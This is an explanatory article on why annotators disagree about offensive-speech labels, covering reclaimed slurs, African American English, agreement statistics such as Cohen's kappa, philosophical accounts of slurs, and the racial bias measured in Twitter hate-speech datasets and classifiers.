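# In-group and out-group disagreement over offensive-speech labels: reclaimed slurs and African American English

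## What is an offensive-speech label, and who counts as in-group?

An offensive-speech label is a judgement on whether a piece of text is offensive, hateful or otherwise harmful. Social media platforms screen posts with classifiers, programs that learn to categorise text from examples already labelled by people, called annotators. Annotators often disagree, partly along group lines. Members of a group that a slur targets may see nothing hostile in a post that outsiders mark as harmful. This matters most for African American English and for slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed, because mistaken labels there can lead platforms to silence people whom moderation should protect.

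### From a tweet to a trained model

In *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) used the usual method to build a dataset that later researchers have reused. They searched Twitter for terms that internet users had identified as hate speech and collected the timelines of the 33,458 users they found, 85.4 million tweets in all. From these they drew about 25,000 tweets that contained at least one of the terms. Workers on CrowdFlower, a site that pays people for small online tasks, labeled each tweet as hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, or neither. The workers had a definition and a warning that no single word, however offensive, makes a tweet hate speech. At least three workers judged each tweet, and the researchers kept the label that most of them chose (majority vote). They then trained a classifier on the 24,802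 tweets that had a majority label.

Starting from a list of slurs strongly affects what ends up in the data. In the version that *HateCheck* (2020), a set of tests for hate speech classifiers, later used, 77.4% of the tweets are labeled offensive, 5.8% hateful and only 16.8% neither. A purely random sample, however, contains too few abusive tweets to train on. In *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018) put them at between 0.1% and 3% of the total, depending on the label. They therefore mixed random tweets with "boosted" ones, which had a strongly negative tone and at least one word from a list of offensive terms. Whether the tweets come from a slur list or a boosted sample, annotators see far more slurs, including friendly uses, than an ordinary reader would.

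Annotators may also know little about the people who wrote the posts. Of the annotators who labelled the 80,000 tweets for Founta and colleagues, 48% came from Venezuela and 9.8% from the United States. The study reports its annotators' gender, age, income, education and nationality, but not their race.

Majority vote then removes most traces of disagreement. In the data of Davidson and colleagues, a majority chose hate speech for about 5% of tweets, but the choice was unanimous for only 1.3%, so about three in four hate speech labels had at least one dissenter. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) object in *Annotators with Attitudes* that most earlier work assumed one correct label per post and found it by averaging a few judgements. In the larger of their two studies, for which they sought racially diverse annotators, 13% of the annotators were Black. If a project drew three annotators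 per post at random from such a pool, about two thirds of the posts would have no Black annotator. Black annotators would be the majority on fewer than 5% of posts, so a view that only they held would rarely decide the label.

A classifier trained on the winning labels tends to reproduce them. Davidson and colleagues separated hate speech from offensive language partly because they knew that some African Americans use a form of the n-word in everyday conversation. Their classifier, a simple statistical model that much newer ones have since replaced, still labelled some casual uses of the word as hate speech. The annotators had labelled such tweets offensive, so the classifier would have marked everyday talk as offensive even if it had matched their labels. If the talk was harmless, the annotators' label was itself a false positive, a harmless text marked as harmful.

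The problem extends beyond moderation to AI assistants, whose developers use the same kind of judgement. Annotators rate or compare replies, and a program called a reward model learns to predict those ratings and guides the assistant's training. Safety filters, which block some requests and replies, also learn from examples that someone has labelled harmful or harmless.

### African American English and reclaimed slurs

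African American English (AAE) is a set of varieties of US English, ranging from vernacular speech to forms close to the standard. Many but not all Black Americans use it, as do some people who are not Black. Like all language varieties, those of AAE follow rules. For instance, "He be late" means that he is habitually late, not that he is late now, and a second negative reinforces the first instead of cancelling it. These features have no bearing on whether a text insults anyone. Sap and colleagues showed annotators five AAE posts with no vulgar words and no anti-Black content. One begins "ain't no problem in cutting ppl off" and advises saving the space for people who give something back. Classifiers have nonetheless flagged harmless AAE posts as toxic.

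A reclaimed slur is a slur that members of the targeted group use among themselves or to describe themselves, without contempt. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, study the n-word among Black people, the f-word among LGBTQIA+ people and the b-word among women. Part of a group may reclaim a slur while the rest reject it. Public acceptance of the three words also differs widely. The b-word appears in the names of restaurants and lip balms, while the n-word remains taboo and people have lost jobs over it. Davidson and colleagues found the n-word ending in "-er" mostly in hate speech, and the form ending in "-a" in both hateful and merely offensive tweets. A post can combine AAE with a reclaimed slur, but much AAE contains no slur, and the f-word has no special connection with the dialect.

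### The author's group and the annotator's group

"In-group" can describe the author of a post or the annotator who labels it. An in-group author or annotator belongs to the group that the slur targets or that the dialect is associated with. Discussions of bias in labels can easily confuse the two roles. The table gives possible readings of an invented post, "Ten years of putting up with me. Happy birthday to my n-word," for each combination of in-group or out-group author and annotator. These are not findings about how people read such posts.

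| | In-group annotator (Black) | Out-group annotator (not Black) |
|---|---|---|
| **In-group author (Black)** | May recognise an affectionate use, or may dislike the word from anyone | May take the word for an insult, or may know the usage and let it pass |
| **Out-group author (not Black)** | May object that the author has no business using the word, however warm the message | May think the friendly tone makes it harmless, or may object to the word whoever uses it |

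Annotators know whether they belong to the relevant group, but they usually have to guess whether the author does. Chance and colleagues showed annotators only the text of each post, without the profile picture, follower network or other people's reactions, any of which might have helped them guess. Every annotator belonged to a group that had reclaimed the slur. The researchers asked each one to suppose first that the author was in-group and then that the author was out-group, and to say each time whether a moderation model should report the post as hate speech. Because the text stayed the same, a changed answer suggests that the author's supposed group made the difference. But annotators who saw both questions side by side could easily tell what was being compared, and may have separated the two cases more sharply than they would in ordinary reading. The study also had no out-group annotators.

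Most datasets do not allow even this much. Davidson and colleagues share no demographic information about the people who wrote the tweets and describe their annotators only as CrowdFlower workers, so nobody can tell which of the four combinations of writer and annotator produced a given label.

In-group membership is not always clear-cut. Chance and colleagues relied on self-reported identity in a survey and let people who belonged to several groups choose which slur to label. One of their interviewees, a trans person, did not reclaim the f-word and regarded it as out-group language because it seemed to belong more to cisgender gay men, although they would count as in-group in a survey that asks about LGBTQIA+ identity. With AAE, the uncertainty is more about whether the post's author is in-group, since researchers often have to infer the dialect from the post. For a second, larger set of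 posts, Sap and colleagues used a detector that works from the text alone. Its scores have a correlation of 0.60 with those of detectors that take more account of race, which they consider strong, but a high AAE score still does not prove that the author is Black.

### Why 92% agreement can be a poor score

Suppose two annotators each judge the same 100 posts as harmless or offensive. They agree that 90 are harmless and that 2 are offensive. They split on the other 8, each of them alone in calling 4 of these offensive. Raw agreement is 92%, which sounds excellent. But each annotator called 94 posts harmless and 6 offensive, and two people who handed out labels in those proportions without reading a word would agree about 88.7% of the time (0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06). Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of inter-annotator agreement for two people, expresses how much of the room above chance the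 annotators actually covered:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In this example, kappa is (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or 0.29. If the annotators still disagree on 8 posts but agree that half of the other 92 are harmless and half are offensive, chance agreement drops to 50% and kappa rises to 0.84.

| | Both say harmless | Both say offensive | Split | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
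|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive posts are rare | 90 | 2 | 8 | 92% | 88.7% | 0.29 |
| Even mix | 46 | 46 | 8 | 92% | 50% | 0.84 |

This also happens with real data. In *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) describe two examiners who agreed on 53 of 60 dogs' eyes but had a kappa of only 0.18, because nearly every eye passed. Rebalancing the data while keeping the same number of disagreements raised kappa to 0.77. *Measuring agreement among several raters* points out that the effect extends to all kappa-like measures.

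Artstein and Poesio argue in *Inter-Coder Agreement for CL* that the low score is deserved, because annotators who mark everything as harmless will have high agreement without telling anything apart. The test is whether they pick out the same rare cases. They show that when one category is rare, kappa is close to the proportion of one annotator's posts in that category that the other annotator also put there. In the example, this proportion is 2 out of 6.

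Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of annotators and can be used when some of them skipped posts. It estimates chance from everyone's labels pooled together, whereas Cohen's kappa uses how often each annotator chose each label. The two measures usually give similar values, and alpha for the two rows of the table is again 0.29 and 0.84. For both measures, 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and a negative score is agreement worse than chance. Researchers often look for 0.80 or more, though this cut-off is a convention.

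CrowdFlower's 92% agreement score for the tweets of Davidson and colleagues is hard to interpret. It is the platform's own score, not a kappa or an alpha. Two annotators who assigned the three labels at random, in the proportions of the finished dataset, would already agree on about 63% of the tweets. A low kappa or alpha is also ambiguous because it may come from careless work or from a real difference of opinion. If Black annotators all agreed with each other, and the other annotators all agreed with each other, but the two groups disagreed, the score for the whole pool could look the same as if individual errors were scattered across it. Only separate scores for each group would distinguish the two cases.

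### Asking for an opinion or asking for a rule

Some of the disagreement depends on what annotators think their task is. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish descriptive from prescriptive annotation. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own views, as in a detailed opinion survey. In prescriptive annotation, they set those views aside and apply a written rule, as a company's moderators do with its content policy. Disagreement in a descriptive dataset may be what the researchers wanted to find, but in a prescriptive one it means that someone misapplied the rule or that the rule needs revising.

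To show the contrast, they took 200 tweets from the data of Davidson and colleagues on which the original annotators had split two to one, and gave them to three groups of 20 annotators in the UK. One group answered whether they personally felt each tweet was hateful. Another judged whether it met the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines to consult. A control group answered the same question about criteria with only a brief definition.

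| Group | Average raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa (for more than two annotators) |
|---|---|---|
| Own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Brief definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Asking the control group for an objective judgement and giving them a definition did not improve agreement, and those annotators seem to have relied on their own opinions. The researchers deliberately chose contested tweets, so the scores are weak evidence of how much annotators would agree on ordinary posts. They recorded only the annotators' age, location and gender, so the experiment cannot show whether guidelines narrow a gap between racial groups.

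Much of the existing data falls between the descriptive and prescriptive approaches. Röttger and colleagues judge that Davidson and colleagues' dataset fits neither clearly, Founta and colleagues' dataset leans towards the prescriptive, and Sap and colleagues' work is firmly descriptive. In one dataset, "offensive" may therefore mean that most annotators took offence, while in another it may mean that the post broke a rule.

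A prescriptive approach moves the dispute over reclaimed slurs from labelling posts to writing the guideline. The guideline could count the n-word as hateful from anyone, or exempt friendly use by Black authors. Annotators could agree almost perfectly when applying the blanket ban, but that would not make the ban right. They could not apply the exemption without knowing who wrote the post. Röttger and colleagues warn that choosing which belief to write down can leave out minority views if marginalised people have no part in the choice.

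Even when a guideline is careful, the finished data usually doesn't show how annotators used it. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record, for every text, both the label they chose and the guidelines they relied on. For the birthday post, such a record could distinguish an annotator who applied a ban on the word from one who thought the message insulted the friend.

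## Why can a slur be friendly from one speaker and hostile from another?

Philosophers of language disagree about why a slur can be hostile from a bigot but not from a friend. Some think the word has acquired a second meaning. Others think it keeps its old meaning, which the friend is mocking, or that the offence comes from breaking a ban that exempts members of the targeted group. The disagreement matters for labels because each explanation makes a friendly use depend on a different fact, and an annotator can see only some of these facts in a post.

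Four invented messages help compare the explanations. A Black man writes "Happy birthday to my n-word" to a friend. The same man uses the word with contempt about another Black man. A white friend, with his permission, sends him the same birthday greeting. Someone describing a quarrel writes, "Then he called me the n-word," with the word spelled out.

### A second meaning

*Pride and Prejudiced* (Jeshion, 2020) treats a reclaimed slur as polysemous, meaning that one word has two related senses. *Slur Reclamation* (Jusińska, 2021) summarises the four stages in which the friendly sense develops. At first the word has only its established conventions. Some speakers then use it in a new way, whether or not they intend to change it, and others imitate them. Eventually the word gains new conventions, which either replace the old ones or exist beside them.

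Jeshion distinguishes two kinds of reclamation. In pride reclamation, people sincerely use the slur as a name for themselves, show pride in belonging to the group, and present the word to everyone as a fitting name. "Queer" is the standard example. In insular reclamation, which Jeshion illustrates with the n-word and the b-word, members of the group use the slur with one another to express camaraderie in the face of oppression, and they do not offer it to outsiders. This use starts as irony, much like mock insults between friends, and as it spreads, the word comes to signal fellowship by convention. Because pride reclamation presents the word to everyone, outsiders may end up saying "queer" with the group's tacit approval, but friendly use of the n-word among Black people does not give others the same permission.

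The activists who handed out the flyer "Queers Read This" at New York's Pride in 1990 wanted "queer" to be a confrontational word that would unite people outside sexual and gender norms. Much of the public took it as a synonym for "gay", and it is now mostly an umbrella term. Anyone may use the word politely, but people have also kept using it as an insult, so a post that contains it can still be hostile.

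A second, friendly sense does not by itself explain why the speaker's identity matters, since anyone can say "bank" and mean the side of a river. Anderson and Lepore raised this objection in 2013, and Ritchie (2017), in *Social Identity, Indexicality, and the Appropriation of Slurs*, calls it the Appropriation Worry. Jeshion answers that insular uses express camaraderie in a shared experience of discrimination, which outsiders have not had. This is a good reason for outsiders to avoid the word. It is less clear whether an outsider who says it anyway fails to express the friendly sense or expresses it without having the right to.

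Ritchie proposes that the friendly meaning of a reclaimed slur contains a hidden "we". "We" is an indexical, a word whose reference depends on the speaker's situation, in this case the groups the speaker belongs to. A woman who says "We are less likely to contract the disease than men are" can mean women in general, but a man cannot mean that with the same sentence. Ritchie's example of a reclaimed slur, masked here, is "I'm going out with my b-words tonight." On either reading, the speaker is going out with some women. The hostile reading adds that they are despicable for being women, and the friendly one adds that "we women" are laudable for being women. Since "we women" presupposes that the speaker is a woman, a man cannot produce the friendly reading, and his listeners hear either the insult or a defective sentence. The hidden word has to be "we" rather than "I" because a woman with a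 low opinion of herself can still use the slur warmly about women in general.

Cepollaro (2017) replies in *Let's Not Worry about the Reclamation Worry* that the facts can be explained without such a complex semantics. The hidden praise is also hard to find in some in-group uses. Popa-Wyatt reports in *Reclamation* that Anderson's later work describes Black speakers using the n-word for camaraderie, for mild derogation or as a neutral description. Ritchie offers a repair to anyone who already believes that reclaimed slurs are ambiguous, but does not argue that they are.

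### An echo of the insult

Claudia Bianchi proposed in 2014 that a friendly speaker echoes the contempt other people express with a slur, while making it plain that he rejects it. This explains friendly uses without giving the word a second meaning. Similarly, someone who says "Lovely weather" in a downpour may be echoing a cheerful forecast to mock it. In one of Bianchi's examples, two gay friends, Al and Bob, are discussing a new colleague, Tom, and Al says he is sure that Tom is an f-word. Al sincerely asserts that Tom is gay and mocks only the idea that gay people deserve contempt.

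Bianchi treats the speaker's membership of the group as evidence of his attitude. For a slur to be friendly, listeners have to recognise that the speaker rejects the insult, and if he is gay they have a strong reason to think he does. A straight friend may reject it just as firmly but can rarely make this unmistakable, especially to someone who overhears. Bianchi allows exceptions for selected outsiders in tightly controlled settings, such as academics who write about "queer" topics.

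She also separates deliberate political reclamation from banter between friends. Ritchie doubts that banter with a slur is ever free of politics. People constantly use "jackass" in jokes, but the word has not gained a positive meaning. Ritchie thinks this is because it does not target an oppressed group.

Irony explains some established uses poorly. People who chant "We're here, we're queer" mean it, and Jeshion argues that pride reclamation doesn't need mockery and often lacks it. Bianchi accepts that "queer" and "gay" no longer echo anything and that their meaning or force has changed. Jusińska therefore combines the two accounts, proposing that a slur gains its new sense through repeated echoes. The combined account fits the histories better than either one alone. It also implies that, while a slur is still changing, some people use it ironically and others out of habit, and their posts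 may look the same.

### A ban with exemptions

Anderson and Lepore argue that a slur offends because saying it breaks a prohibition on the word, not because of what the word means. On this view, reclamation exempts members of the targeted group from the prohibition. This is the simplest explanation of why the speaker matters. It also explains why a slur can shock even inside quotation marks, since a person who quotes the word still says or writes it.

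Critics ask why people prohibited the word in the first place, and the obvious answer is that something was already wrong with it. Swear words are taboo too, but most do not demean a group. An exemption from the ban also does not explain the warmth of the birthday greeting. If being Black is enough to lift the ban, the Black man who uses the n-word with contempt has broken no rule, although he has plainly insulted someone. If the exemption covers only friendly uses, the ban is no longer a full explanation, because one must first know what makes a use friendly.

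Lepore has since developed a different view with Stojnić, that the offence comes from articulating the slur. Antony (2025), in *A Defense of Lexical Accounts of Slurs*, objects that people take offence because they recognise the sounds as a particular word. She argues that a word-based account better explains how words become or stop being slurs, and why reclaimed words still offend when used as slurs.

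Scholars also differ about quoting slurs. According to *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024), it seems more acceptable for outsiders to quote or discuss a slur than to use it in other ways, because they may have a neutral or even positive view of the group. Ritchie warns that merely mentioning a slur can do serious harm. She therefore keeps mentions to a minimum and develops her account using the b-word, which she considers less offensive from outsiders than some other reclaimed slurs.

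### Outsiders with permission

Most accounts assume that only members of the targeted group reclaim its slurs. Cepollaro and López de Sa argue in *Who Reclaims Slurs?* (2022) that this is only approximately true, because outsiders also succeed in special circumstances. Jeshion and Popa-Wyatt hold that only the targets can start reclaiming a slur. Popa-Wyatt treats friendly use by a target's close friends as an occasional extension of a practice that the group has already established. On her account, a slur assigns its target a subordinate role and the speaker a dominant one, and outsiders who mean well often fail because they easily evoke the role of the oppressor.

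A Brazilian case that Ritchie mentions shows that a slur's targets can be hard to identify. Rival football supporters taunted fans of the club Flamengo with a slur for people who live in slums, and the fans adopted it as a term of solidarity. The fans count as insiders only if the group is defined as the people rivals insulted with the slur, rather than as slum residents.

A more ordinary difficulty arises when a white person has a Black friend's permission to use the n-word. The law professor Randall Kennedy thinks a white person can properly feel authorised to do so within a particular relationship. Ritchie suggests two ways to fit this into her account. The white speaker may count as a member of the group for that conversation, or he may literally utter a slur while everyone present understands that he means solidarity. Both depend on what the people in the conversation know about each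 other, which an annotator reading the message later does not know. Cepollaro and López de Sa's account does not make the annotator's job easier, because someone would still have to recognise the special circumstances.

### Can the words settle the label?

The table applies the accounts to the four messages. Where the philosophers did not discuss a case, the entry is an inference from their view.

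| Account | Greeting from a Black friend | Insult from a Black speaker | Greeting from a white friend with permission | Witness's quotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two senses (Jeshion) | Friendly sense | Old sense, which the word still has | Generally prohibited, because the n-word's reclamation is insular | Reports the old sense without adopting it |
| Hidden "we" (Ritchie) | Friendly, since "we" includes the speaker | Old sense, which members can also use | Fails, unless he counts as an insider or all present see that he means no insult | Reports the old sense without adopting it |
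| Echo (Bianchi) | Mocks the contempt | Expresses the contempt | Friendly only if nobody could mistake his attitude | Attributes the contempt to someone else |
| Ban (Anderson and Lepore) | Exempt | Exempt, if membership is enough | Breaks the ban, unless the exemption extends to him | Breaks the ban |
| Outsiders can reclaim (Cepollaro and López de Sa) | Reclaimed | Not reclaimed | Can be reclaimed in special circumstances | Not an act of reclamation |

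On each of these accounts, an annotator needs more than the n-word itself to choose a label, but what else they need differs. If Jeshion is right, the annotator has to work out which sense the author intended, and the rest of the post may be enough, just as the word "river" can show which sense of "bank" is meant. The author's group matters less for a pride-reclaimed word such as "queer". If Ritchie is right, the author's group helps make the friendly reading possible, so an annotator who sees only the text lacks a fact needed to label it. If Bianchi is right, the label depends on the author's attitude, and group membership is one clue to it among others, such as tone or a known friendship.

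The prohibition account comes closest to supporting a simple list of banned words. A program could flag every occurrence and then check only whether the author is exempt. But it would flag the witness, and it would treat the Black man's greeting and his insult alike. A speaker-dependent label, which can differ for the same words depending on who wrote them, would also fail on the insult if it were based only on the author's group. Whether platforms should try to find out who is speaking is a separate policy question.

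Spelling helps a little in telling friendly uses from hostile ones. The form of the n-word ending in "-a" is common in friendly use, and some people regard it as a separate word that belongs to Black speakers. But the linguist Jacquelyn Rahman, whom Popa-Wyatt cites, traces the ending to a general rule of AAE pronunciation, which can drop the "r" at the end of an unstressed syllable. An "-a" may therefore reflect the author's pronunciation rather than their attitude.

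The same problem arises without slurs. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) gives the example of "reading" and "shade" in queer communities, which resemble hostile speech and can be told apart from it only with knowledge about the speaker that is not in the text. It adds that some terms change faster than the systems that interpret them. In Jeshion's terms, a label may be right while only a few people use a slur in a new way, but become wrong once that use is a convention.

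### Does calling oneself a slur weaken it?

People who reclaim a slur often hope to stop others from using it to hurt them. Galinsky and colleagues tested this idea in ten experiments, published in 2013 as *The Reappropriation of Stigmatizing Labels*. In the first, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *How To Defuse a Hateful Slur*, volunteers thought of a slur used against their own social group. Half then recalled a time when their group had power, and the other half recalled an experience of powerlessness. Afterward, everyone said how willing they were to label themselves with the slur. Group power made people more willing to do so, but individual power did not.

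In other experiments, people felt more powerful after labelling themselves with a slur, and observers saw both them and their group as more powerful. Participants also judged the slur less negatively afterwards, and perceived power statistically accounted for this change. The effects appeared with derogatory words such as "queer" and the b-word, but not with "woman" or "straight".

Galinsky and colleagues infer a feedback loop in which a group needs some power before its members will reclaim a slur, and reclaiming it then increases the group's perceived power. Popa-Wyatt finds the same order of events in history. Some of the first recorded public uses of the n-word as a self-label, by comedians such as Dick Gregory and Richard Pryor, came after the civil rights reforms of the 1960s, and public campaigns for "queer" came after gay people had won a degree of acceptance. Two histories that fit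 the model are weak evidence for it, especially because in-group uses of the n-word long predate the reforms. The first experiment also differs somewhat from real reclamation, because its volunteers included white people who thought of slurs against whites.

Later results are mixed. In *The Use and Perception of Reclaimed Group Labels* (Klysing, Braun and colleagues, 2024), 276 participants read about a gay man or a lesbian woman who self-labelled with a descriptive term, the word "queer", or a derogatory slur. Participants saw the gay man as having less agency when he used the slur than when he used the other labels, but the slur made no difference to his perceived influence or effectiveness. The choice of label had no effect on the lesbian woman's perceived power. Reading a short description of a stranger may be a poor test of a practice that depends on solidarity, although many people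 encounter reclaimed slurs this way online.

*I am, I am not* (Cheng, Whitson and Wang, 2025) compared reclaiming a slur with rejecting it. According to Kellogg Insight's *To Reclaim a Slur or Reject It?* (2026), most of its seven studies showed people a member of a stigmatised group who said either "I am" or "I am not" followed by the slur. In one, the speaker was a Latino man posting on X. In another, the group and the slur were fictional, so that nobody had existing feelings about them. Observers rated the word less negatively when the speaker reclaimed it, but they liked the speaker less and thought them less worthy of a job or promotion. In another study, participants chatted online with someone called Minji, who mentioned a personal blog. They were significantly less likely to endorse Minji as leader for the next task if the blog's title reclaimed an anti-Asian slur. The backlash came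 mainly from observers who believed most strongly that existing social hierarchies are fair. An annotator could therefore dislike someone for using a slur in a post while finding the word itself less offensive.

### Should a slur be reclaimed at all?

Members of targeted groups disagree about whether anyone should reclaim slurs. The philosopher Lynne Tirrell calls the two sides reclaimers and absolutists. Both want to end the practices that slurs support. Reclaimers want to claim a slur as their own and change its value, while absolutists believe it will always be derogatory and everyone should stop using it.

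Rahman traces the history of the n-word to explain why some Black Americans are attached to it. White speakers at first used the word relatively neutrally, and it became a racist slur in the 19th century, as the abolition movement grew and more African Americans became free. Black people began using it themselves within the slave community. Rahman connects their use with an "identity of survivor" and argues that, as a name people chose for themselves, the word shows how at least some African Americans see themselves and their community. Kennedy also defends the practice. He finds it implausible that the many assertive, politically progressive African Americans who use the word do so out of self-hatred, and thinks they use it to defy racial subordination.

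The writer Jabari Asim disagrees. In a 2007 book, he argues that Black people who embrace the language that helped to dehumanise them "shackle ourselves to those corrupt white delusions." The philosopher J. L. A. Garcia thinks that reclaimed uses still implicitly carry the stigma and can also harden resentment and a sense of separation. Kennedy reports that other African Americans object to friendly use because they think it creates an atmosphere of acceptance and so reinforces white onlookers' negative view of Black people. The dispute extends beyond the n-word. Some LGBT people reject "queer" because of its past as a slur, and fear that using it as a self-label strengthens the stigma.

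Recent research gives some support to the worry about onlookers. Petrova (2026), in *Reclaimed hate speech backfires by desensitizing listeners, study finds*, reports on experiments in which hearing reclaimed homophobic statements made some heterosexual listeners less sensitive to ordinary hate speech. Galinsky and colleagues count it a success when people judge a slur less negatively. For absolutists, the same change could be a loss if it means listeners no longer notice when a bigot uses the word. Which side is right depends partly on whether the hostile use loses its force along with the friendly one, which a rating of the word alone cannot show.

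The dispute also makes an in-group annotator's label harder to interpret. A Black annotator who labels the birthday greeting offensive may have recognised the affection and still object to the word. So some disagreement among in-group annotators may remain even when they all understand what the author meant.

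## How does African American English come to be labelled offensive?

Some swear words, and a form of the n-word, have non-hostile uses in everyday African American English (AAE). An annotator who does not know these uses may label an ordinary remark offensive, and a classifier trained on such labels can learn to associate the dialect itself with offensiveness. Researchers have found that tweets in AAE are labelled offensive more often than other tweets in widely used Twitter datasets. It is less clear how much of this difference comes from annotators misreading the dialect.

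### Words that sound obscene to outsiders

The linguist Arthur Spears described these uses in a 1998 study of "so-called obscenity" in AAE. He argued that the n-word, the b-word, "shit" and "ass" have undergone semantic bleaching, according to Language Jones' *Semantic Bleaching of Taboo Words, and New Pronouns in AAVE*. In semantic bleaching, a word loses part of its specific meaning as people apply it more widely. For example, "I saw his ass yesterday" can simply mean "I saw him yesterday", with "his ass" functioning as a pronoun.

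In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) used Perspective to score two of Spears's AAE phrases and their equivalents in other American English. Perspective, a tool from Google's sister company Jigsaw, estimates how toxic a text is. Its training labels came from annotators who saw only the text of each comment.

| AAE phrase | Toxicity score | Equivalent | Toxicity score |
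|---|---|---|---|
| "I saw his ass yesterday." | 95% | "I saw him yesterday." | 6% |
| "Wussup, n-word!" | 90% | "What's up, bro!" | 7% |

Much newer systems exist, but the pairs show how far a single word could move a score when the message stayed the same.

In *A View of the ‘N-Word’ from Sociolinguistics*, written for general readers in Diverse: Issues In Higher Education, Spears treats the form ending in "-a" as a separate word. He considers it neutral in itself and able to express a good, bad or indifferent attitude, much as "Republican" can be praise or an insult. In many Black neighbourhoods, he writes, it is the most common word for any male of any race. Someone may ask a group of women "Where y'all n-words goin?" just to find out where they are going. Spears also quotes a churchgoer who routinely condemned the word but asked why n-words always had to be using it so much.

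Jones and Hall (2019), in *Grammatical Reanalysis and the multiple N-words in African American English*, argue that some speakers have turned the n-word into a pronoun. In "a n-word haven't made myself dinner yet", "a n-word" means "I", which is why "myself" follows it rather than "himself". They also cite a tweet whose author finds it disrespectful when "a n-word call his girl a b-word". Here "a n-word" means "a man". An annotator who does not know this usage could count two slurs in the tweet, even though its author is objecting to an insult.

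These uses differ from the birthday greeting in the previous section, which is harmless because it is affectionate. A speaker who uses the word to mean "a man" or "I" may not be expressing affection, solidarity or irony. Annotators who know that Black friends use the word warmly could therefore still mislabel a neutral use as offensive if they look for signs of warmth.

Spears describes how people talk, and he says that their feelings about a word do not determine how a community uses it. But offensiveness labels often record feelings. One Black reader replied to his article that they had stopped using the n-word because both forms mean the same thing. The linguistic evidence shows that a use can be ordinary in AAE, but not that every AAE speaker would call it inoffensive.

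### The pattern in two Twitter datasets

In the 2019 study, Sap and colleagues examined two collections of tweets, the Davidson dataset (Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues, 2017) and the Founta dataset (Founta and colleagues, 2018). Neither records the race or dialect of the tweets' authors, so Sap and colleagues used a statistical model that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor had built from about 60 million tweets with known locations. The model had learned which words were typical of areas with many Black residents, according to the US census, and which were typical of white areas. It uses the words in a tweet to estimate the probability that the tweet is in AAE or in "white-aligned" English.

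They then measured the correlation between the AAE probability and each label. A correlation of 1 means the two rise together in a perfect linear relationship, 0 means they have no linear relationship, and a negative value means one tends to fall as the other rises.

| Dataset | Label | Tweets with the label | Correlation with AAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Offensive | 19,190 | 0.42 |
| Davidson | Hate speech | 1,430 | −0.06 |
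| Davidson | Neither | 4,163 | −0.41 |
| Founta | Abusive | 27,150 | 0.35 |
| Founta | Hateful | 4,965 | 0.14 |
| Founta | None of the categories | 53,851 | −0.31 |

In both datasets, the more a tweet resembled AAE, the more likely annotators were to call it offensive or abusive. A correlation of 0.42 is substantial, but the AAE score accounts for only about 18% of the variation in the "offensive" label (0.42 squared). Annotators of the Davidson dataset were slightly less likely to label a tweet as hate speech if it resembled AAE. The separate category for offensive language seems to have kept many of these tweets from being labelled hate speech, but that would not help the people who wrote them on a platform that also hides offensive posts.

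Sap and colleagues next trained a classifier on each dataset and tested it on tweets they had held back. The classifier trained on the Davidson dataset marked 46.3% of the AAE tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive as offensive, compared with 9.0% of such tweets in white-aligned English. The classifier trained on the Founta dataset wrongly marked 26.0% of such AAE tweets as abusive, compared with 4.5% of white-aligned ones. Both classifiers were small neural networks of a kind that newer models have replaced.

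Overall accuracy would not have revealed the problem. The first classifier agreed with the annotators on 94.3% of AAE tweets but only 87.5% of white-aligned ones. It could do so well on AAE because annotators had labelled nearly all of those tweets offensive. It misclassified 5.7% of AAE tweets, including 46.3% of those without an offensive label, so tweets without that label made up at most about 12% of the AAE total (5.7 / 46.3). A classifier that called every AAE tweet in the test set offensive would therefore have agreed with the annotators at least 88% of the time. The 46.3% figure is also based on fewer than 500 tweets, because the whole test set had only about 3,700.

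These false positives include only text that the classifier labelled offensive and the annotators did not. The gap between 46.3% and 9.0% therefore shows how much the classifier added to any bias in the annotators' labels. It doesn't reflect harmless AAE that the annotators themselves had labelled offensive.

The difference also appeared in tweets from outside the two datasets. In a collection of 56 million tweets, the classifier trained on the Davidson dataset gave AAE tweets an average probability of 38.7% of being offensive, and white-aligned tweets 18.5%. In a second collection, from 4,132 survey participants who had reported their own race, the averages were 20.0% for Black authors and 13.5% for white authors. This second comparison is useful because it doesn't involve guessing anyone's dialect. The gap may be smaller because many Black participants wrote few tweets in AAE, since the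 AAE score had a correlation of only 0.21 with being Black in this group.

### Are annotators reacting to the dialect or to a few words?

The model that detects AAE relies on vocabulary, and annotators may be reacting to the same words. For example, the "-a" form of the n-word might both raise a tweet's AAE score and prompt annotators to choose "offensive". AAE scores would then correlate with offensive labels even if no other feature of the dialect affected annotators' choices.

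To check this, Sap and colleagues took each word in turn, removed all the tweets that contained it, and recalculated the correlations. Almost all of them held up. The exception was the correlation between AAE and the "hateful" label in the Founta dataset, which fell from 0.14 to 0.05 when they removed tweets containing the "-a" form of the n-word. No single word therefore explains the main results, but a handful of words together still could.

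Even if they did, the labels might still be biased. If Spears is right that these words are often neutral in AAE, annotators who react to them are making the mistake he describes. But if many of the tweets use the words as insults, "offensive" is the right label for those tweets. A correlation cannot distinguish between the two cases. Having AAE speakers relabel the same tweets would test this directly, but this study did not do that.

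The way the tweets were collected may also exaggerate the pattern. The Davidson dataset was built by searching for a list of terms, some of which are common in AAE. The search therefore returned many AAE tweets, but only ones with words that annotators were likely to object to. The boosted tweets in the Founta dataset may have had a similar but weaker effect.

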